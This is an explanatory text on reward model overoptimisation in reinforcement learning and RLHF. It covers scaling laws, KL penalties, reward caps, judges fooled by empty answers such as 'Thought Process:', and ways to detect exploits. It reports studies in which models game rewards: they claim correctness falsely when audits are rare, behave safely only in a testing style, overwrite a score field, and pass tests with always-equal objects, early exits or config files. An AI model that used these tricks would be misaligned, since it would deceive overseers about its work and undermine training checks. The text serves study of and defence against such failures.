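The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A higher a makes the true reward rise faster, while a higher b makes it level off and fall sooner. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

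The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero. In this example, the peak is at ln d = 1, so d is 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4. At a KL divergence of 54.6, the policy is no better than before training. For any values of a and b, that point comes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Lowering b slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1 and raises the true reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger proxies had a lower b, while a stayed about the same. More data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but going through the same data four times did not.

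The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the proxy score, though more slowly. If the reward and the noise have the same variance, for example, it rises by half a point for each point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore think that most of the decline comes from outputs unlike those in the training data, where the proxy is no longer accurate. For example,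 if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length even when answers have become far too long.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a slightly different formula, R = d(a − bd), for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

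The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of training, since its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The experiments also leave out labeling errors, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Human labelers can be fooled, as they were by the simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object, and a proxy trained on their labels could learn the mistake.

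### Later tests of the law

*Direct alignment algorithms* adjust a language model using comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests the same formula on these methods. It replaces the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

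The law also gives a prediction for training in rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the earlier example, a single round that stops at the peak gives a gain of 1.36. Splitting the same distance into two rounds gives 2.30, and four rounds give 3.24. Each doubling adds the same amount. This can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds became too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold model, found that overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models improved. But the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

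The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. To see why, imagine that the true rewards of possible answers are random draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at best they can identify the best answer among 2M. The expected value of the best of N draws grows only as about √(2 ln N). The limit on KL divergence has a similar effect, because a policy with a KL limit of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers.

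If this is right, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a looser one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidate answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the predicted curve, which uses the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for a straight line in M. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better than log M. Under either form, the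 benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so they do not test the formula for reinforcement learning.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

If the true reward peaks at a moderate KL divergence, designers can try to keep the policy close to that point. A common way to do this is a *KL penalty*, which changes the quantity that training maximises to

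average learned reward − λ × KL

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r̂/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, but one scores 1 point higher. With λ = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With λ = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

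In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward, but a judge preferred the model's answers more often. This fits the earlier finding if training with the weaker penalty had gone past the peak.

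*Early stopping* ends training before the true reward has fallen far. It is hard to know when to stop, because the learned reward may still be rising. If the formula holds, the timing doesn't have to be exact. In the example where the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, stopping at half that divergence gives 95% of the highest true reward, and stopping at twice the peak divergence gives 92%. Timing matters much more if the agent suddenly finds a gap, as in the simple calculation above, where the final change took less than 3% of the training.

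Designers can also look for signs of exploitation during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector indicates exploitation. With the language model Llama2-7B, this led to better answers than training with a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. According to the paper, this is because the penalty restricts the policy throughout training, even while the reward model is still useful. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the comparison depends on its preferences.

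A KL penalty may offer little protection against reward pits. Suppose a robot's starting policy takes a wrong turn one time in 100, and its usual actions after that turn keep it going in circles. Training raises the probability of the wrong turn to 99% and changes nothing else. This adds about 4.5 to the KL divergence when the robot reaches the turn, however many laps follow. The false reward grows with each lap, so in a long episode it can easily outweigh the penalty. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and others, who found that penalties on changes in actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the states the agent visits.

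### When rare errors are very large

A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues proved this for *heavy-tailed* errors, where the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x increases. Extreme errors are therefore more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an extreme score. In an example with two reward models, the starting policy's probability of producing an output that scores above x is 1/x³ under the heavy-tailed model and e⁻ˣ under the light-tailed one. In each row of the table, the trained policy produces an extreme output more often than the starting policy does, and the relative probabilities of all other outputs stay the same.

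| Score of the extreme outputs | How often the policy produces one | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average learned reward rises by about 15 points in every row with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the policy can get this increase with almost no KL divergence. In the last row, it gives an ordinary output 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true reward may be hardly any better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

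The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the last row, the starting policy produces an extreme output once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find one, though a search that uses the reward model's weights might. Kwa and colleagues also think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the learned reward and the KL divergence than to make the divergence vanish.

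One study looked for heavy tails by sampling outputs and plotting the distribution of their reward scores. The Starling reward model's scores for 16,000 short chatbot texts were roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's scores for 30,000 such sequences were ambiguous. Sequences found with gradients did not suggest a heavy tail either. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 but add about 13 to the KL divergence. However, samples of this size can't reveal errors that occur once in a million outputs.

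Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's reward models were not independent of the true reward, because the features that earned undeserved reward also made answers worse. Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones that Kwa and colleagues tested.

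Errors that depend on the true reward can do harm even if they average zero. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers but scores very good and very bad ones exactly. Some mediocre answers will get extremely high scores by chance. If the errors are large enough, most of the answers with the highest scores will be mediocre.

### Capping the reward

A *bounded reward* has a maximum, so an agent can't make up for thousands of ordinary outputs with one extremely high score. This prevents the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause, if the cap applies to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function only to the average reward can make things worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the bounded value, so a KL penalty favours the policy that gets its high average from very rare extreme outputs.

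In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, lowering the cap had a similar effect to strengthening the KL penalty. The paper also compares S-shaped functions, which turn the learned reward into a score between two limits. Functions that were steepest near the starting policy's average score worked better because the model could learn quickly at first and gained less and less from high rewards. A function that started slowly and then levelled off abruptly led to lower scores early in training and exploitation later, even though it was bounded.

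A cap can also remove information that the agent needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few very large gains and losses may matter more than all the others. With a low cap on gains and losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a large profit to a moderate one, or to avoid ruin more than an ordinary loss. Caps can be harmless in other tasks, and researchers commonly limit changes in score to between −1 and 1 when training agents on Atari games.

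Capping rewards can make reward pits worse. In the earlier comparison, a loop gave 1 point every 5 steps and a goal gave 10 points after 20 steps, so the goal was worth more at some discount factors. If a designer capped each reward at 1 point, the goal would give only 1 point and the loop's rewards would not change. The loop would then be worth more at every discount factor, because its first lap alone would give as many points as the goal, 15 steps sooner.

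## Language models trained against learned judges

An agent in a game or a simulated room can keep collecting a mistaken reward by staying in a state that the reward function overrates. A language model usually can't do this, because it writes one answer to a prompt, receives one score and moves on to the next prompt. It can still collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly if one kind of answer scores well on almost every prompt.

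### One trick for every prompt

Suppose a language model can solve 60% of the problems in its training set, and its evaluator accepts every correct solution. If the evaluator also accepts some empty phrase on 90% of the problems, giving that phrase as the answer earns 900 points over 1,000 problems, while trying to solve them earns 600. Discounting doesn't affect this comparison because each answer is scored separately. The phrase earns more whenever the evaluator accepts it more often than the model can solve the problem, so its advantage is largest on hard problems.

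A trick like this can also spread quickly, because the same weights produce every answer. When training rewards a phrase on one prompt, the phrase becomes more likely on other prompts too, including ones not yet used in training. By contrast, an Atari agent that finds a gap in one room must return to that room to exploit it again. A gap that exists for only one prompt does little damage, however, since that prompt may come up only once in training.

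The evaluator may be a reward model like those described so far, which outputs a number. It may also be a *judge*, a language model that reads the answer along with written instructions and gives a verdict in words. Developers use judges when a simple program can't check an answer, for example because people can phrase the correct answer in many ways.

### Answers with almost no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, received the question, a correct reference answer and the trained model's response, and output a "yes" or "no" verdict on whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

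During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was far too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting model would have written exactly "Thought Process:" and nothing else once in a million attempts. Writing it every time would give a KL divergence of about 14, and so a penalty of only 0.14, while the judge's reward averaged about 0.9. (Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the rewards during training, so the actual balance was somewhat different.)

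They then tested other judges with ten empty responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried each response on about 18,000 questions from five collections, two of general questions and three of mathematics problems. None of the ten answers any of the questions, so every "yes" from a judge is a false positive. The general-purpose judges had instructions to say "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

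| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one collection. Developers fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM to check answers. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

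In training, a judge's highest acceptance rate matters more than its average, because one phrase would be enough to ruin a run. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, but accepted "Solution" on only 0.1% of them. An average over the ten responses makes this judge look fairly safe.

### Why large judges accept empty answers

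A larger judge can be easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the 72B model accepted empty responses about five times as often as the 7B model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance would predict. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few false positives. The false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

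Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own. These usually match, so the judge outputs "yes" whatever the response contains. They partly tested this by removing the question from the judge's instructions, so that it had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate then fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and from 79% to 3% on the harder problems of MATH.

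On open-ended questions from the NaturalReasoning collection, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must contribute to it. Removing the question is also less practical there, because a judge may need it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The average false positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

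### Training a judge to reject them

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had marked right or wrong. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically describe what the solution will do and contain no result, so they were all labelled wrong. None of the ten test responses was among these sentences. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on the combined data and called them Master-RMs.

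The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, compared with 0.8% and 5.4% for the 32-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge also agreed with the researchers' hand marking of 500 real answers as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply become harsher.

Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on the original 160,000 answers, had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, so most of the improvement did not come from the 20,000 added sentences. The added sentences helped most on NaturalReasoning, where they reduced the average from 5.2% to 0.7%.

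The evidence for the repair is also incomplete, because Zhao and colleagues report no training run against the repaired judges, and a model in training tries far more than ten responses. They searched 1.5 million short texts for close matches to the old phrases and found new ones that fooled GPT-4o. One of these, "Let's do this step by step.", got a "yes" on half of the GSM8K problems. They suggest that future work also look at phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a check of the result.

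### Length, flattery and formatting

Other gaps are milder because the answers still have content. The evaluator gives some credit for a feature that often accompanies good answers, so training produces more of that feature than intended. This makes each answer only a little worse, but it affects the answers to almost every prompt.

Length is the most familiar example. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that people often find a complex answer hard to check and treat its length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model fitted to their choices learns the same association, and the language model trained against it pads its answers with repetition and empty phrases. They also cite a later study by Zheng and others, in which process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, gave longer steps higher scores even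 when the logic was the same.

Scoring each step can also bring back looping within a single answer. If training adds up positive scores, they act like a positive offset and favour extra steps. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models that repeat thoughts and make useless self-corrections, especially when the reward favours many logical steps.

Training can also make answers much shorter, as it did in the run that ended in "Thought Process:", where the judge had to check only whether the final answer was right.

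*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Annotators may prefer answers that confirm their own views, and a reward model can learn from this to score agreement highly. In their survey, Wang and colleagues report that Pandey and others measured sycophancy with Beacon, a test that makes a model choose between two answers to a prompt. Among the twelve models tested, the larger ones were more sycophantic, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their greater ability to infer what the user believes. However, testing finished models can't show how much of their sycophancy came from the reward model, because models can also learn to agree with people from the text they first trained on.

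In Zhao and colleagues' search for new phrases, GPT-4o accepted the single word "Solution" on 40% of GSM8K problems and "Solution:" on 37%, but "The solution" on only 8%. None of the three contains any mathematics. The first two look like a heading above a worked answer, while the third looks like the start of a sentence, so formatting may explain the gap, although the wording also differs slightly.

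### How features survive in a compressed reward

Wang and colleagues explain such gaps with their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People want an answer to have many features, such as being true, safe and suitably worded. An evaluator reduces these features to a single score, so it gives the same score to answers that people would rate very differently. Length is easy to detect, so it keeps its influence on the score, while conciseness is harder to detect and may lose its influence. They call the features that remain "survivor features".

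Training then increases these features, a step the survey calls amplification, because that is easier than improving the answer. Developers may respond by updating the evaluator and retraining the model, but Wang and colleagues argue that the two can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spot.

When compression is an evaluator's only flaw, training can still make valid answers more common. Suppose a model answers 10% of problems with a valid proof, 40% with a convincing fake, and 50% with an obvious failure. The evaluator gives both kinds of proof a score of 1 and the failures 0. Under a KL penalty, answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so there are still four fakes for every valid proof after training. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the model ends up with about 20% valid proofs and 80% fakes. The learned reward rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the share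 of valid proofs doubles.

The true reward falls only if the evaluator scores fake proofs above valid ones. If the fakes score 1.1 instead of 1, the share of valid proofs drops to about 8%, lower than before training. A survivor feature, such as greater length or a more confident tone, can give the fakes that small advantage.

The hypothesis is useful for organising known cases, but it doesn't predict which features will survive in a particular evaluator. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that a symptom such as reward overoptimisation does not identify the mechanism that produced it, and that each proposed mechanism needs its own evidence.

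The empty answer "Thought process:" could be a survivor feature, because many good solutions begin that way. A blank space is much harder to explain this way, yet LLaMA3-70B accepted it on at least 77% of the questions in every collection. Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that the judge solves the question and ignores the response, fits the blank space better. If they are right, the error comes from ignoring the answer rather than from compressing its features badly.

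### Whether an exploit carries over

A trick learned against one judge can work on others. The phrase "Thought process:" came from a training run against Qwen2.5-72B, but LLaMA3-70B accepted it on 73% to 91% of questions, depending on the collection. GPT-4o accepted it on 1.5% to 29%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 0.5% to 34%. Switching judges therefore gives uncertain protection, even if the new judge comes from a different company.

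Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that learning one exploit may make a model better at finding others. Most of the experiments described below used hand-written programs as evaluators, so they are only indirect evidence about learned judges.

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented a study of four training games with deliberate loopholes. IBM Research describes them in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*:

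- In the first game, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to respond safely to the style associated with testing and unsafely to the other.
- In the second, models answered questions and reported whether they had answered correctly, with occasional audits. When audits were infrequent, the models claimed to be right regardless of the truth.
- In the third, models wrote summaries, and the reward measured how many short sequences of words overlapped. The models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful to readers.
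- In the fourth, models submitted code in a data file that also contained a field for the score. They learned to change the score directly, which is reward tampering.

The word-overlap measure is a formula, and the score field belongs to an automated pipeline. IBM Research mentions no learned reward model in any of the games.

In the audit game, a small change in how often answers are checked may change the best policy. Suppose a false claim earns 1 point if nobody audits it and loses 4 points if someone does, while admitting a wrong answer earns nothing. Lying then has a positive expected reward when audits cover fewer than 20% of answers. IBM Research reports that models in this game found the exploit by chance and then repeated it because it earned reward.

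The team then tested whether models trained on one exploit did better at another. They generally either succeeded at the new exploit directly or discovered it sooner in training. A second model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more often. This result is less surprising, because such training teaches a model to copy that output. IBM Research reports the direction of these effects but gives no rates, so its account doesn't show how large they are.

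### What remains after an exploit stops paying

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang measured what happens to a model that has learned to exploit its reward when that reward changes. They trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them according to the share of tests each program passed, so this evaluator was also coded, not learned.

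The test suite was incomplete and had three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, stop running before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The true reward came from a complete test suite that the main training runs did not use. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite but less than 0.1 on the complete one.

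The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Its pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of solutions that were hacks first reached a sustained 25% around step 164 and eventually rose to about 65%.

Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of solutions throughout training. They asked it whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two other language models graded the replies. The model began to do well on the first question around step 27, on the second around step 47 and on the third around step 103, all before it hacked regularly. Beigi and colleagues call this combination of abilities *proxy reward internalisation*. They found that higher scores on the three questions predicted more hacking 20 steps later,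 even among versions of the model that hacked at similar rates at the time.

Around step 180, when about 40% of solutions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In three copies, they fixed two weaknesses and left one open. After 60 more steps, hacks that used the open weakness made up 49–61% of solutions and 85–91% of all hacks. Fixing most of the known weaknesses had redirected the hacking but not reduced it.

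Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the complete suite. Hacks fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model did almost as well as before on the three questions. After 80 steps, they switched this copy back to the faulty suite. Hacks returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Part of that difference arises because the original 164 steps include the time the model spent learning to solve the problems and finding the exploits by chance, whereas the copy had already done both. A fairer comparison would train a fresh model on the complete suite first and then switch it to the faulty one. Similarly, a model that moves from one weakness to another may be returning to an exploit it had already tried by step 180. The experiments are good evidence that an accurate reward can suppress an exploit without removing the ability to use it, but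 weaker evidence that the model had become better at finding new exploits.

Beigi and colleagues also tried to interfere with the ability directly by removing patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with high scores on the three questions. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. But more solutions failed even the incomplete suite, so the model did not simply go back to solving the problems properly.

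### Comparisons between finished models

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests transfer to unfamiliar material more directly. It trains models to exploit loopholes in regulations and closes each loophole once a model has found it. Models trained only on historical regulations were then tested on artificial ones with planted loopholes. The best of several versions found a share of the loopholes more than 15 percentage points higher than models trained on the artificial regulations did. A typical version would show a smaller advantage, but the result suggests that practice on varied, realistic loopholes can teach more than practice on planted ones.

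Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of published models in which the second had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They tested the models on eight tasks where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one task, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checker looks only at the format of the answer. The second model in each pair exploited such flaws 32% to 170% more often than the first.

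Much of this further training used programs to check mathematics and code, although some of the models also trained against reward models. The weaker models sometimes did not get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

Thaman (2026) found a larger difference in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests models on multi-step tasks that require software tools and are again graded by programs. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on worked examples. Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

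In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the average increase was 301% on coding tasks but 43% on the others. They suggest this may be because many of the models' training tasks involved code. If so, exploits carry over to new tasks, but much more readily when those tasks resemble the ones where the model learned them.

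## Finding gaps and repairing the reward model

A designer can find some gaps before training by checking what return the reward model gives to behaviour of known quality. Other gaps become apparent only when an agent starts to exploit them. The designer then has to notice that the agent's behaviour has changed, work out what the agent is doing, and correct the reward model without opening a new gap.

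### Ranking known behaviour before training

For the first check, which needs no agent, the designer collects a few complete trajectories that people can easily rank, such as a success, a failure, an episode of standing still and an episode of going in circles. The designer then adds up the learned reward over each one. If the totals put any pair in the wrong order, the reward model has a fault. Annotators usually judge clips of a second or two, so this may be the first time anyone compares whole episodes. An error too small to matter in a clip can add up over the hundreds of steps in an episode.

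Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include this test among eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. They applied it to rewards that researchers wrote by hand for self-driving cars, and noted that designers can also use it on learned ones. In one trajectory, the car drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination. In the other, it never left its parking place. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the first a higher return. This can happen when the reward for covering half the distance is larger than the penalty for crashing.

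A reward function can also rank the outcomes correctly and still accept far too much risk. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −5. If a policy completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, it does exactly as well as staying parked when

10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. The agent would therefore gain by driving even if it crashed on nearly two trips out of three. To make driving worthwhile only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at −9,990.

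Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine driving rewards. Even under the strictest, driving scored higher than parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. With a large crash penalty, though, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves.

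Rewards learned from comparisons may be especially likely to fail this second test, because a label records that people prefer a parked car to a crash but not how strongly they prefer it.

Both tests cover only the behaviour the designer thought to include. For example, a check on the recorded episodes would probably have missed the spinning arm in *Reacher*.

### Signals during training

During training, the designer needs a measure of success that isn't used to train the agent, such as human judgments of a random sample of episodes. The clearest warning is a learned return that keeps rising while this held-out measure falls, but it can come late. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three tasks with known exploits. When the exploit was agreeing with the user, learned reward and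 true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. When the exploit was writing long answers, performance peaked early and then declined. In coding tasks where the model could cheat on the tests, performance collapsed abruptly, and sooner than in the other two.

Rating episodes takes time, so samples tend to be small. If 30 out of 40 episodes succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The raters may also have the same blind spot as the annotators, as they would if they watched the simulated hand through the same camera. The held-out measure will then rise along with the learned reward.

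Other signals take less work to collect, and a program can compute them for every episode. One is the share of steps that return the agent to a state it has already visited in that episode. This share rises when the agent goes in circles, but the program can miss a loop if the state includes a clock or if each lap differs slightly from the last. It will also raise false alarms when the task calls for repetition, as backflips do. For a language model, the program can count identical answers to different prompts. In the run that ended in "Thought Process:", this count would have exposed the problem without a judge.

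Another signal that is easy to compute is the share of episodes that reach the time limit. An agent that can keep collecting reward in a loop has no incentive to leave it, so this share rises as looping becomes more common. The measure is useless if all episodes have the same length, and it misses agents that learn to end episodes early, which produce unusually short episodes instead.

The designer can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same data with different starting weights or a different order of examples, and measure how much their scores differ. The models tend to disagree about states unlike those in their data, so growing disagreement suggests that the agent has moved into unfamiliar states. However, this method won't detect a mistake that all the models make.

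A gap that makes the agent only slightly worse may not trigger any of these signals. For example, Knox and colleagues mention a racing-game reward that favoured the centre of the track. The trained car always tried to stay there instead of taking the best line.

### Reading a training log

Suppose a robot has to carry a box through a doorway to a shelf. An episode ends when the robot puts the box down or after 400 steps, and there is no discounting. Before training, the designer checks four trajectories. Delivering the box earns 50 points, while standing still, circling in the middle of the room and dropping the box each earn about 10, so the reward model passes. The designer then trains an agent and rates 40 episodes after every 100,000 steps. The figures in this log are invented:

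| Training steps | Learned return | Success rate | Episodes at time limit | Repeated states | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 0.12 |
| 200,000 | 32 | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0.10 |
| 300,000 | 40 | 75% | 10% | 12% | 0.09 |
| 400,000 | 46 | 75% | 18% | 19% | 0.09 |
| 500,000 | 58 | 60% | 35% | 35% | 0.10 |
| 600,000 | 80 | 15% | 83% | 75% | 0.10 |

The first sign comes at 400,000 steps, when more episodes run out of time and more states repeat, yet the learned return goes up. Half the episodes also ran out of time at the start of training, but the return was low then because the robot couldn't do the task. The success rate hasn't changed at 400,000 steps, and with only 40 rated episodes, even its later fall to 60% could be chance.

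The designer now sorts the episodes by learned return and watches the ones at the top. Successful episodes all earn about 50 points, but some of the episodes that ran out of time earn about 90. In these, the robot carries the box through the doorway, backs out and goes through again.

Another check that Knox and colleagues recommend can help the designer find out whether the reward model is causing the unwanted behaviour. The designer takes a trajectory with the behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compares the two returns. In the edited version, the robot goes through the doorway once and continues to the shelf. This earns 50 points, compared with 90 for the loop, so the robot is maximising its reward correctly and the reward model is wrong. If the edited version had earned more, poor training would have been the more likely cause.

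The rewards for single steps explain the loop. Going through the doorway earns 6 points and backing out loses 2, so each 16-step lap earns 4. The annotators had often seen the robot go through the doorway in the right direction but rarely seen it come back. Every member of the ensemble learned from the same labels and overrates the doorway by about the same amount, so the last column hardly changes.

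### Labelling the exploit and refitting

The most direct repair is online feedback. Annotators compare clips of the exploit with clips of better behaviour, the program refits the reward model to the old and new labels, and training continues.

The clips have to be long enough to show what is wrong. A 10-step clip might only show the robot moving towards the shelf, and an annotator who preferred that clip would make the gap worse. A 25-step clip of the loop always contains at least one full lap.

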